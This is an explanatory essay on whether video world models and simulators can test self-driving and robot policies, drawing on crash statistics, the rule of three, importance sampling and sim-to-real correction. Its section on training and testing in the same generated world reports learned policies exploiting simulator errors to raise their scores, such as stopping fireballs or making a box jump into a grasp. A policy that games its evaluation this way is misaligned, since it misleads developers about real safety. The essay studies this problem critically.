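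Waymo pointed Axios to its safety record. According to the company's own peer-reviewed research, over 127 million miles without a human driver, its cars had a tenth as many crashes causing serious injury or death as human drivers would have had. This is strong evidence about the Waymo Driver but much weaker evidence about the simulator, because Waymo also tests on tracks and public roads and could have produced good software even if the generated tests had contributed little. Most of those miles also came before the company announced the World Model.

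Waymo also uses a more efficient variant of the model for long scenes and large-scale simulation. Waymo says this variant keeps high realism, but checking the full model would not confirm that. For example, NVIDIA's fast decoder nearly doubled the Fréchet distance of OmniDreams (lower is better), even though the main network was unchanged.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon who works on the safety of self-driving cars, told Axios, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo could use its own recordings as ground truth, since its software, rather than a human, has driven roughly 200 million miles. It could rerun generated versions of those drives with the same software version and publish how often the car behaves as it did on the road. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says that using simulated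 data both to build and to validate world models will lead to deaths. A comparison with real drives would answer that objection, provided the drives were not also in the model's training data.

### Too few real failures

Even if a company published all of this, most of the drives it compared would be safe ones. Wayve cites a figure of one crash per 535,000 miles, or about 860,000 kilometres, for American drivers. A 20-second clip at 40 km/h covers 222 metres, so roughly one clip in 3.9 million would contain a crash. A random set of 501 clips would have about a 1 in 7,700 chance of including one. A simulator that could not produce crashes would therefore almost certainly match the real outcome in every clip in the set.

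A robot policy that succeeds half the time produces about 40 real failures in 80 trials, which researchers can compare with generated ones. Robotics studies can therefore report how often a world model shows a failure as a success, while driving studies mostly report planned paths, policy rankings in another simulator, or how closely generated video resembles real video.

More driving on real roads does little to show how well a simulator predicts crashes. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test for Level 4* (2026) reports that Baidu presented its own world model, Apollo World, as an "examiner" for driverless cars. Yet each new version of Baidu's driving software must still cover more than 700,000 kilometres of real road, with a safety operator on board and without a dangerous situation, before it carries passengers. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a version crashes less often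 than an American driver, Baidu would need about 2.6 million kilometres without a crash, which would leave it no crashes to compare with the simulator's results.

Safety operators' interventions also remove some of the evidence needed to check generated tests. When an operator takes the wheel, the recording shows what the software did up to that moment, but not whether the vehicle would have hit anything. A generated rollout of the same scene can continue to a collision, but there is no real outcome to compare it with.

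Developers can make better use of the few crashes they have by running the same version of the driving software in a generated copy of the scene, starting a few seconds before impact, to see whether it crashes again. If it did so in all of ten cases, they could be 95 per cent confident that the simulator reproduces at least 74 per cent of such crashes, so it might still miss about one in four. In some cases another driver will have hit the self-driving car while it was stationary, and these test the simulated traffic more than the driving software.

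Track tests with soft dummies can safely produce more failures. If the dummy steps out closer to the car on each run, even a good driving policy will eventually hit it, and engineers can check whether the policy fails at the same distance in the generated version. A hundred such runs would contain more real failures than a fleet might have in millions of kilometres. They would cover a pedestrian stepping out in front of a car at town speeds, but not a wrong-way driver on a motorway.

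## Training and testing in the same generated world

Premise 5 requires a simulator's errors to be independent of the policy being tested. That is hard to guarantee if the policy was trained in the same simulator, because it can raise its score by learning to exploit those errors.

Three of the uses that Wu and colleagues list for video world models are relevant here. As a *data engine*, the model generates clips that another network learns from as it would from recordings. As a *training environment*, it responds to a policy's actions while the policy learns by trial and error. As a *test environment*, it responds in the same way, but the policy no longer changes.

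The harm an error causes depends on how the world model is used. If a training clip shows a badly drawn cyclist, the policy learns something false, which a test on real footage can reveal. In a training environment, a cyclist who vanishes just before impact rewards the policy for driving at cyclists. If the same model is then used for testing, the policy passes because the cyclist vanishes again.

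### What training on generated scenes has achieved

*Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (Ren, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used NVIDIA video models to generate driving data. It started with recorded clips that had labelled lanes and vehicles. A language model rewrote each clip's caption for seven conditions, such as fog, snow and night. A video model then generated each version with the original layout, so the labels still applied. An automatic check discarded 3 per cent of the results.

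Adding generated clips to a training set of 2,000 real ones improved a lane detector's results on 2,800 other real clips. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and false lines, rose from 0.532 to 0.566 overall and from 0.458 to 0.506 in rain. Using ordinary image filters to imitate bad weather and darkness instead raised the scores to only 0.548 and 0.483. The benefit of generated clips shrank as real data grew. In fog, they improved the score by 9.4 per cent with 2,000 real clips but by 2.4 per cent with 20,000. Too much generated data could also lower scores. On Waymo recordings, a vehicle detector's score rose from 0.446 to 0.459 with one generated clip for every two real ones, but fell to 0.439 with equal numbers. All these tests used real video, so the detectors could not have scored higher by learning the generator's mistakes.

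*World Engine* (2026) trained a driving policy by trial and error in reconstructed scenes rather than generated video. It first ran the policy against recorded traffic to find scenes where the policy crashed or left the road. It then rebuilt those scenes in 3D, used a learned traffic model to vary what other drivers did, and rewarded the policy for safety, comfort and progress. A penalty kept the policy close to its original behaviour.

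The test used 288 difficult scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded drives. The policy's success rate rose from 73.7 to 88.9 per cent, so failures fell from 76 to 32. The developers estimate that matching this with recordings alone would take about ten times as much data. With training on fixed synthetic replays, the success rate reached 87.2 per cent, but the policy's score for progress along the route fell from 46.7 to 32.5. It may have passed more tests by driving more slowly, since a slow car is less likely to hit anything in four seconds.

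Both success rates come from World Engine's own simulator, so some of the gain could reflect practice with that simulator, even though the test scenes were new. This objection applies less to two other results. On recorded images of rare scenes, the policy's open-loop planning score rose from 47.1 to 59.8. The developers also applied the method to Huawei's production driving system and drove about 200 kilometres in Shanghai, where the original policy needed one safety intervention and the retrained one needed none. The road result is encouraging but weak evidence, because a policy that averages one intervention every 200 kilometres would complete that distance without any 37 per cent of the time. The largest improvement for Huawei's system, a 45.5 per cent fall in collisions over 643 cut-in tests, was also measured in simulation.

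In *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025), Goff, Hogan and colleagues at comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance software openpilot, trained a driving policy in generated video and then ran it on real roads. Their world model receives both the earlier and later parts of a recorded drive, so it can predict how a human driver would return to the recorded route after drifting off it. The policy drives in the generated video and learns to copy those corrections.

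They compared this policy with one trained only on recordings and one trained in a *reprojective* simulator, which estimates the distance to everything in a recorded image and shifts the pixels to match a new camera position. The closed-loop tests used MetaDrive, a conventional simulator built by another group.

| | Recordings only | Reprojective simulator | World model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane-centring tests passed, out of 24 | 5 | 24 | 24 |
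| Lane changes completed, out of 20 | 8 | 20 | 19 |
| Planning error on recorded drives (lower is better) | 0.361 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| Share of distance with the system switched on | – | 48.1% | 52.5% |

The policy with the lowest error on recorded drives failed most of the closed-loop tests, because it had never practised recovering from its own mistakes. The last row covers 40,026 trips that 500 openpilot users made over about two months with the policy trained in the world model. These trips show that the policy's steering works on real roads, but they are much weaker evidence of safety, since a person supervised every trip and conventional cruise control handled the speed.

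The world model also generated too small a sideways movement when Goff and colleagues commanded a half-metre drift to one side. The policy learned to steer anyway, but this error would matter in a test, so a simulator can be good enough for training without being accurate enough for testing.

### How a policy comes to exploit a simulator

The best-known example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which trained a network to predict a level of a Doom-based game in which monsters shoot fireballs and the player has to dodge them. The network learned from 10,000 episodes of random play. Ha and Schmidhuber then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely inside the predicted game. In some episodes, the controller used tricks that don't work in the real game. Some of its movements stopped the monsters from ever firing, and others put out fireballs as they formed.

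Ha and Schmidhuber used a setting called *temperature* to control how random the predictions were. They trained controllers at five temperatures and measured how many time steps each survived, up to 2,100.

| Temperature | Score in the predicted game | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

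A player that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the real game, so the controller with the nearly perfect predicted score was no better than chance. At the lowest temperature, the monsters failed to fire whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn from. Adding randomness made the controller's tricks unreliable, but too much made the predicted game too hard to learn in.

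Even at the best temperature for training, the predicted score was 16 per cent too low. This error is harmless in training, where developers may want the simulated world to be harder than the real one, but a test has to match reality. The best settings for training and testing can therefore differ.

A policy can also benefit from errors much less obvious than a vanishing fireball. Let $J(\pi)$ be the real performance of policy $\pi$, and $e(\pi)$ the simulator's error for that policy. The simulated score is

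$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + e(\pi)$$

Training searches for a policy with a high $\hat J$, and a simulator error in a policy's favor raises $\hat J$ just as better driving does. The more policies training compares, the more error tends to inflate the highest score. Suppose the policies are all equally good in reality, and the errors in their simulated scores are independent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the policy with the highest simulated score will look about 3 points better than it is if there are ten policies, and about 6.5 points better if there are 1,000.

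*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives this problem a formal definition. A simulator is exploitable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi)$$

The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. The only exceptions are simulators that rank every policy exactly as reality does and those that give every policy the same score. The proof does not establish how large the reversals are or whether training will find them. For a more lenient definition, the paper derives a time horizon within which a policy cannot exploit the model. Still, correct rankings of six or eight existing policies offer limited reassurance, because training can reach policies that were not in the comparison.

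Video world models have the same weakness. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's policy in generated video to lift a box by its handle. In one rollout, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into the robot's grasp. In another, the box slid towards the hand even though the hand stayed well away from it.

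Amigo and colleagues used these exploits to repair the simulator. They ran the exploiting policy on the real robot, recorded the results, and trained the world model further on the recordings. After seven rounds and 4.4 hours of new data, a policy trained in the corrected world lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method, succeeded in 1 of 10, so a simulator can suit one training method and not another. The repair is practical because a humanoid that reaches for a box and misses does little damage. A car's policy that relies on cyclists vanishing could not be safely tested this way on a public road.

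Goff and colleagues found a subtler exploit in their reprojective simulator. Its images became more distorted as the car moved away from the recorded route, and the policy learned to infer from the distortion how far the car had strayed and which way to steer back. Real cameras do not provide this clue. To counter the exploit, they added noise that limited the information passing from the image network to the steering network to about 700 bits, roughly 90 letters of plain text. The limit makes the image network less likely to encode the distortion, but it could also remove rare details that matter for safety.

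*HaWMPO* (2026) describes a more targeted remedy for robots, using a separate network to find badly hallucinated stretches of video and reduce their influence on training. *WoVR* (2026) shortens the stretches the model must predict and updates the simulator as the policy changes. Both methods can reduce exploitation, but neither can remove an error that looks plausible and is not contradicted by any real recording.

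### The policy built from OmniDreams

NVIDIA has built a driving policy from OmniDreams itself, which is a hard case for premise 5. According to *NVIDIA OmniDreams*, the developers started with an early version of the one-camera video model that had not yet been trained to follow the world-scenario map. They added a telephoto camera and the car's last 1.6 seconds of motion as inputs, then trained the network to predict the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. The policy has about 2 billion parameters, compared with about 10 billion for Alpamayo 1.5.

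This policy learned to predict recorded video and human driving together, rather than by trial and error in the generated world, so it could not discover tricks that earned reward there, as the humanoid's policy did. The concern is that it shares much of its network with the simulator. If that network draws brake lights in a particular way, the policy may recognise such brake lights unusually well.

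The policy collided in 4.2 per cent of 574 recorded scenes in NuRec, against 6.9 per cent for Alpamayo 1.5. Memorisation cannot explain the lower rate, because NVIDIA left out the scenes on which the policy had trained. Nor can familiarity with generated images, because the test scenes were recorded. Most of the difference was in rear collisions, which depend heavily on the simulated traffic. The rate of front and side collisions was 1.3 per cent, against 1.6 for Alpamayo 1.5, a difference of about two scenes.

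In the later comparison on 501 scenes, the policy ranked first in both OmniDreams and NuRec. If it had led only in OmniDreams, familiarity with the images would be the obvious suspect. Leading in both makes that explanation unlikely for the ranking, but the size of the lead could still include a home advantage. Let $I$ be an incident rate, with $A$ for Alpamayo 1.5, $W$ for the policy built from OmniDreams, $O$ for OmniDreams and $N$ for NuRec. The home advantage is

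$$(I_{A,O} - I_{W,O}) - (I_{A,N} - I_{W,N})$$

If the policy led by 5 percentage points in OmniDreams and 3 in NuRec, 2 points of its lead would depend on which simulator supplied the images.

Testing in the second simulator cannot reveal errors it shares with the first, such as those in AlpaSim's traffic and physics. Both simulators also started from the same recorded scenes, so neither set of results would include a hazard missing from those scenes.

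### Shared data and shared blind spots

Suppose a policy reacts badly to people in powered wheelchairs because its training recordings contain very few of them. A world model trained on the same recordings may rarely generate them, or may make them look more like cyclists. Tests in that world model would then include too few of the road users the policy handles badly.

Let $f_k$ be the real share of scenario $k$, $g_k$ its share in the generated tests, and $p_k$ the chance that the policy fails in it. The generated failure rate differs from the real one by

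$$\sum_k (g_k - f_k)\,p_k$$

Omissions unrelated to the policy's weaknesses would tend to do little harm, but a simulator trained on the same data as the policy generates too few of the scenes in which the policy often fails ($g_k$ is too low where $p_k$ is high). For example, suppose 1 per cent of real scenes are unfamiliar, and the policy fails in 10 per cent of those but in only 0.1 per cent of the rest. Its real failure rate is 0.2 per cent. If the simulator generates unfamiliar scenes a tenth as often as they occur in reality, the failure rate in simulation is 0.11 per cent, which understates the real rate by almost half.

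Testers can correct how often the tests include hazards they have thought of, but they cannot easily account for a hazard that nobody adds or that the model renders as something more familiar.

The way NVIDIA prepared OmniDreams' training data shows how such a gap could arise. It used a detector to put boxes around road users and discarded clips in which the labels were too uncertain. This removes mistakes, but it may also remove strange vehicles, because the detector's labels for them are more likely to be uncertain. If a tester later used the same detector to build a test scene and it missed such a vehicle, the scene would have no box for the vehicle, and AlpaSim could not register a collision with it.

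Robotics experiments provide evidence that a simulator is less reliable where its training data has gaps. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) found that models trained on expert demonstrations did better on demonstrated actions but often showed the wrong motion or broken video for others. Training on a wider range of actions reduced these errors. A policy trained on the same demonstrations is also likely to be weak outside them, but the study did not measure whether the policy and the simulator fail in the same cases.

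A simulator built on a general video model is less likely to have exactly the same gaps as the policy it tests. Cosmos and Genie 3 were trained on far more than driving footage, so they may generate a wheelchair that a policy trained only on fleet recordings handles badly. This benefit is smaller when the policy comes from the same general model as the simulator.

Waymo said in 2025 that it had built its driving software, its simulator and its Critic, which evaluates the driving, on one Waymo Foundation Model. Sharing a model lets an improvement in one part benefit the others. It could also spread a weakness, so that the same type of road user is rare in the simulator, hard for the driving software to recognise and easy for the Critic to overlook. The newer Waymo World Model was developed from Genie 3, so its origins are partly separate from those of the driving software and the Critic.

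### How to make the test more independent

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that evaluating a policy trained in a generated world still requires real interaction or interaction held out from training. Developers can supply this interaction in several ways, each of which catches different errors.

A separately built simulator is good for exposing policies that rely on quirks of one generated world. Goff and colleagues, for example, used MetaDrive, which another group built by conventional methods. A policy that steered by image distortions in the generated world could not have relied on them in MetaDrive. However, MetaDrive's simple graphics and road layouts limit what it can show about rare hazards.

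*WorldArena 2.0* (2026) did something similar for robots. Training policies in learned world models improved their performance in the separate RoboTwin simulator, though they remained behind policies trained in RoboTwin itself. On a real robot, policies from two of the world models completed 25 and 30 per cent of the steps in a bottle-lifting task, up from 10 per cent before that training. Policies can therefore learn useful skills in world models that contain errors, although their performance on the real task was still poor.

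A second simulator is more useful the more its errors differ from those of the first. If two simulators each omit 10 per cent of the hazards that a policy cannot handle, and their omissions are independent, only 1 per cent are missing from both. If both were trained on the same recordings, they could omit the same hazards, so that up to 10 per cent are missing from both and the second simulator adds nothing. A developer who keeps adjusting a policy until it does well in the second simulator gradually turns that simulator into another training environment.

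Holding out data can make the policy and the simulator less alike. Developers often hold out random clips, but two clips from the same street on the same afternoon are very similar, so holding out whole cities or types of event is a stricter test. It is most useful to withhold the data from the policy but not from the simulator. For example, a world model trained on recordings from Oslo could test a policy trained without any data from Norwegian roads, and the generated streets would be based on real footage. If neither was trained on data from Oslo, the developer learns more by comparing the generated streets with real recordings than by running the policy in them.

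This separation deprives the policy of some of the most valuable training footage. It is also hard to enforce for general video models, whose training data may include many videos of any large city. And developers cannot hold out footage of an event that nobody has recorded.

Real-world spot checks do not depend on how either model was trained, but their timing matters. *WoVR+* (2026) compared two robot policies on three tasks, with 120 rollouts of each combination in the world model and another 120 on the real robot. Success rates in the world model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.97. This comparison took place before any policy had trained by trial and error in the world model, so it supports using the model to start training. It cannot show that the agreement holds after such training, when a policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors, so developers should repeat the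 check then.

A few real trials can expose a common exploit but will probably miss a rare one. If 10 per cent of simulated successes depend on an error in the simulator, 30 randomly chosen real trials have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those cases. If the share is 1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 300 trials. Developers can improve the odds by choosing the scenes where training improved the simulated result most, since an exploit is most likely to have helped there. For a car, many of those scenes would be near-collisions, so engineers would have to repeat them on a closed track with soft dummies.

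## What a failure found and a test passed each prove

Premise 6 is that a simulator which matches reality in ordinary cases also matches it in dangerous ones. Few teams have checked this, because doing so requires real outcomes of dangerous situations. Google DeepMind's robotics team made a small start in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* by generating hazardous scenes and then repeating some of them with real props.

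### Hazardous scenes in Veo

The team chose scenes in which the danger depended on both the picture and the instruction. In some, the robot was told to pick up one of several bottles. Other instructions left the exact destination open, such as "put it on the counter" when one free spot was close to the edge or to a person. In other scenes, the robot had to choose a safe grip or path, for example by holding a knife by its handle, or work around someone in its workspace.

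The team ran the policy that had done best in ordinary scenes. Given the instruction "Quick, grab the red block!", the robot reached for the block and touched a person's hand. When told to close a laptop, it closed the lid on a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The robot made the same mistakes when the team set up both scenes with real props.

Both mistakes depend more on where the arm goes than on contact physics. A match would be harder to achieve for a hazard such as a full glass slipping out of the gripper.

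The team reported no failure rates, and two confirmed examples are too few to show how many of Veo's failures are real. If the team had picked two failures at random and confirmed both, the true share of real failures could still be as low as 22 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The examples are also all scenes that went wrong in Veo, so they can't show how often Veo misses a danger. Measuring that would require rebuilding scenes in which the simulated robot behaved safely.

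*SafeStage* (2026) tested four robot policies on tasks with an added safety requirement. The robot completed the task but broke the requirement in 23.9 per cent of all rollouts, or 71 per cent of those in which it completed the task. A general reminder to be safe lowered that share only to 70 per cent. The policies often moved an object without first dealing with whatever was stacked on it or inside it.

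*HazardArena* (2026) describes a way to measure such rates on a real arm. The researchers kept what the policy sees and reads but removed the physical danger. They tested five types of hazard, including ones involving fire and a baby, with two safe instructions and one unsafe instruction for each. They recorded whether the arm ignored an unsafe instruction, started on it and stalled, partly carried it out or completed it. A pass-or-fail score would treat a policy that is too clumsy to cause the hazard as being as safe as one that avoids it.

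### Predicting failures from a single image

*Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reduced the computation needed by editing photographs instead of simulating the robot's movements. The photographs were taken at the beginning of ordinary trials. An image editor changed each photograph, for instance by adding a person close to the table. It made four versions, and a vision-language model chose the best or rejected them all.

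The policy's own network then converted each edited photograph into a list of numbers, and a program measured how far this list was from those for ordinary photographs. Majumdar and colleagues used the policy's known success rate to set a threshold for this distance. If the policy succeeded in 65 per cent of ordinary trials, they set the threshold so that about 35 per cent of ordinary photographs lay beyond it. They took the share of edited photographs beyond the same threshold as the predicted failure rate in the new conditions.

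They compared these predictions with more than 500 real trials of two policies under twelve changes to the scene. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. Part of that error was chance, because a success rate of 50 per cent measured over 20 trials has a standard error of 11 points. The method correctly predicted that changing the table's height would hurt one policy much more than a person standing nearby would. Raising or lowering the table by a few centimetres cut that policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent.

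The predictions also helped to improve that policy. Majumdar and colleagues collected about an hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst. After further training, the policy succeeded two to seven times as often in those conditions.

This method avoids the errors of generated physics, but it measures only how unfamiliar a scene looks to the policy. It cannot distinguish a dropped cup from a struck hand or detect that an object is heavier than it looks. A developer could use it to screen thousands of scenes and run full rollouts of the least familiar ones. This screening would miss hazards in scenes that look familiar, such as an ordinary table with a hand beside a red block.

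### Confirming a failure and trusting a pass

Engineers can check a failure in a generated test by restaging the scene with real hardware. If the generated video shows a gripper hitting a person's hand, and the real gripper then hits a dummy hand, the policy has a fault, however inaccurate the simulator is. Premises 2 to 6 no longer matter for that fault, and the main remaining question is how often such a scene occurs.

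Engineers can repeat a pass on the real robot too, but one real pass does not show that the policy is free of faults. Thousands of generated passes would show that only if every premise held. The simulated car may have stopped too easily, or the other driver may have yielded too readily. A robot may have passed because the video showed it completing a grasp that would have failed in reality, as Li and colleagues observed in an older world model. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared three policies in two world models and on a real robot, and both models tended to make the tasks easier.

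A generated failure that does not recur in reality is harder to interpret. The real props may differ from the generated objects, or the policy may fail only some of the time. If the policy hits the hand in one attempt out of five, three real attempts will all avoid the hand 51 per cent of the time.

Many of the most serious driving failures will remain unconfirmed, because engineers cannot easily recreate a wrong-way driver at motorway speed.

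### When most failures are artefacts

An unconfirmed failure may be an error in the simulator, and these errors make up a larger share of failures as the policy improves. Suppose a policy really fails in one in every 100,000 scenarios, and the simulator produces a false failure in one in every 1,000. A million generated tests would then contain about 10 real failures and 1,000 false ones, so about 99 per cent of the failures would be false.

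If the policy really failed in one scenario in 100, only 9 per cent of the failures found by the same simulator would be false, so it would be far more useful. A simulator that helped engineers find faults early in development can therefore produce mostly false alarms by the time they want to release the product.

Generated tests can still save a lot of work here. Engineers would review about 1,000 videos instead of a million, and some artefacts are obvious, such as a lorry that appears from nowhere.

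Repeating each failed test with new random noise also helps separate real faults from artefacts. Suppose a real fault recurs in 90 per cent of repeats and an artefact in 10 per cent. If engineers repeat all 1,010 failed tests twice and keep those that fail both times, about 8 real faults and 10 artefacts remain. Repeating tests does not remove errors that recur every time, such as a parked van that the model always draws too close.

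### What no failures in *n* tests shows

Suppose a policy passes $n$ independent tests without a single failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one for which that chance is 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

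$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Under what statisticians call the *rule of three*, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent after 300 tests without a failure. Drug companies use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a drug may still cause a side effect that was absent from its trial.

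The rule also applies to subgroups. If a driving policy passes 30,000 tests, 300 of them in heavy rain at night, its overall failure rate on that mix of tests is below 1 in 10,000. Its failure rate in those conditions could still be 1 in 100.

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars for the research organisation RAND. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, their developer would need

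$$\frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. If the developer wanted to estimate the death rate to within 20 per cent, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years.

Even if nobody had died in the 200 million miles Waymo's cars have driven without a human driver, that would show only that the death rate was below 1.5 per 100 million miles. The calculation assumes that the software, roads and traffic stay the same. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion among safety researchers, Philip Koopman objects that such assumptions are normally wrong. Another participant replies that the calculation is still useful, because a claim that fails under these ideal conditions is clearly too optimistic.

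A large company could generate 275 million miles of video. At the four-camera speed of OmniDreams, this would take about 3,000 processors running for a year. But the rule of three would then bound the policy's failure rate only in the generated world, not on the road. If a policy passed three million generated tests without a failure, its failure rate in the generated world would be bounded below one in a million. If the simulator never shows a type of failure that happens once in 10,000 real cases, the real failure rate is at least 100 times that bound.

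False failures make a perfect record hard to achieve. If the simulator produces a false failure once in every 1,000 tests, even a policy that never really fails has only a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. In three million tests, engineers would have to review and dismiss about 3,000 false failures, and any real failure they dismissed by mistake would make the policy look safer than it is.

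### Making rare crashes common

Testers can greatly reduce the number of tests they need by generating dangerous events more often and giving each resulting crash less weight. This is *importance sampling*, the method that corrects for a deliberately difficult set of cut-ins. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extended it to whole drives, in which many vehicles make many decisions.

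They started with a traffic model based on recorded human driving, then trained a network to decide when one of the surrounding vehicles should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, while the others drove normally. Most moments on a road carry no risk and are useless for training, so they left these out, which removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps in one experiment.

Let $s_k$ be the positions and speeds of all vehicles at step $k$, and $u_k$ what the surrounding vehicles do next. If $P$ is the probability of that behaviour in ordinary traffic and $q$ its probability in the test, a crash has the weight

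$$W = \prod_k \frac{P(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}$$

For example, suppose a car cuts in at one opportunity in 1,000 in ordinary traffic and one in 10 in the test. The cut-in contributes a factor of 1/100 to the weight. If the car then brakes sharply, which is 200 times as likely in the test as in ordinary traffic, the combined weight is 1/100 × 1/200 = 1/20,000. The other steps contribute factors too, but these are usually close to 1.

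On a simulated two-lane motorway, the policy crashed about 20,000 times as often in this dangerous traffic as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the two crash rates agreed, and about 91,000 tests in the dangerous traffic gave the same precision as 190 million in ordinary traffic. Feng and colleagues also drove a real car among virtual vehicles on two test tracks, where they needed 156 tests on one and 117 on the other instead of more than 20 million on each.

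They call the results unbiased, by which they mean that the expected crash rate is the same as in their ordinary simulated traffic, which they assume represents the real world. The weights correct for how often the tester stages an event, but not for errors in the simulated outcome. If the simulated brakes are too strong, importance sampling still gives the wrong crash rate, even though it needs far fewer tests. The test-track runs used real brakes, but the other drivers still followed the traffic model.

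Importance sampling also needs $P$, the probability of each behaviour in ordinary traffic. A traffic model that chooses from a list of manoeuvres gives this probability directly. A video model such as CausalDrive generates a street from random noise, and a car may cut in, but the model does not give the probability of that happening. A tester can prompt for aggressive drivers but has no weight to correct the result. Importance sampling therefore suits hybrid simulators better, provided that the software moving the other vehicles has known probabilities.

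The tester must also cover every important way of crashing. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) explains that choosing the test distribution is the critical step, and describes methods that cover all the most likely types of dangerous event. Suppose one type of crash happens once in 10,000 real drives, but the test distribution produces it only once in a million. A run of 91,000 tests has a 91 per cent chance of missing it. The estimated crash rate would then be too low, and the tester could not tell this from the results. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, a different way of training the traffic also led to an underestimate.

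### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

A small number of real trials can correct a large number of simulated ones. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, ran a robot policy on $n$ randomly chosen real scenes and on simulated copies of the same scenes. They also simulated many more scenes. Let $Y_i$ be the real score in scene $i$ and $f_i$ the simulated one, and let $f'_j$ be the scores in the $N$ extra simulations. The simplest version of their estimate is

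$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f'_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

The first term is the average result from the extra simulations, and the second is the simulator's average error in the paired trials. Suppose the policy succeeds in 70 per cent of the extra simulations. In the paired scenes, it succeeds in 80 per cent of the real trials and 72 per cent of the simulated ones. The estimate is 70 + (80 − 72) = 78 per cent.

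This estimate is right on average even if the simulated physics is wrong or the policy reacts oddly to the images, because the real trials measure the combined effect of these errors. However, the real scenes must be a random sample of those that matter, and a poor simulator makes the estimate less precise.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, show how the precision depends on $\rho$, the correlation between real and simulated results in the same scene. They multiply the simulated scores by a number chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. Compared with using the $n$ real trials alone, the variance then shrinks to the fraction

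$$1 - \frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2$$

With a correlation of 0.9 and a very large number of simulations, this is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so 100 real trials are as informative as about 526 would be without the simulator. With a correlation of 0.5, they are only as informative as about 133.

Luo and colleagues, most of whom work at NVIDIA, tested this with real drives and a reconstruction-based simulator. At intersections, the correlation for the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995. There, 138 paired drives plus 781 extra simulations were as informative as 807 real drives alone. For a four-legged robot, however, the correlation for how well it kept to a commanded speed was only 0.07, so the simulator barely improved the estimate.

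The driving result concerns an average distance and does not measure how often that distance falls to zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates averages and may miss rare, severe outcomes.

### One simulator, different correlations

Badithela and colleagues' experiments show why a high correlation is hard to achieve for a safe policy. The experiments used a robot arm, about 120 objects and a physics simulator, and each analysis had 60 paired trials. A score of 1 means complete success.

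| | Diffusion Policy | π0, four starting positions | π0, the three easier positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation within scenes | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of real minus simulated scores | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Real trials saved | over 25% | over 20% | none |

The last two columns are for the same policy, robot and simulator. Leaving out the hardest starting position removed most of the failures, and the correlation disappeared. The policy then succeeded on almost all of the few remaining attempts, and the simulator could not predict which would fail. The correction would have doubled the variance.

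This is direct evidence against premise 6, because the simulator's agreement with reality did not carry over from one set of starting positions to another. The evidence comes from a physics simulator, and Badithela and colleagues leave video models to future work.

DreamTrue's results allow a similar calculation for a video model. It showed about 8 per cent of failures as successes ($a$) and about 11 per cent of successes as failures ($b$). If the real failure rate is $p$ and the generated one is $g$, the correlation within scenes is

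$$\rho = (1-a-b)\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{g(1-g)}}$$

The policies in that comparison failed in 60 per cent of attempts, which gives a correlation of 0.80 between real and simulated results. A hundred paired trials would then be about as informative as 280 real trials alone. For a policy that fails 1 per cent of the time in reality but 12.3 per cent of the time in simulation, the correlation falls to 0.24, and a hundred paired trials would be about as informative as 106 real ones.

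### Agreement between policies

Robotics studies, such as the one by Ma and colleagues, usually report the correlation across policies instead. This measures whether the simulator distinguishes good policies from bad ones, but not whether it distinguishes safe scenes from dangerous ones for a single policy.

Suppose policy A really succeeds in 80 of 100 scenes and policy B in 20. A simulator could match both totals even if its successes fell on random scenes. For each policy, the correlation between simulated and real outcomes across scenes would then be about zero, and pairing real trials with simulated ones would gain nothing.

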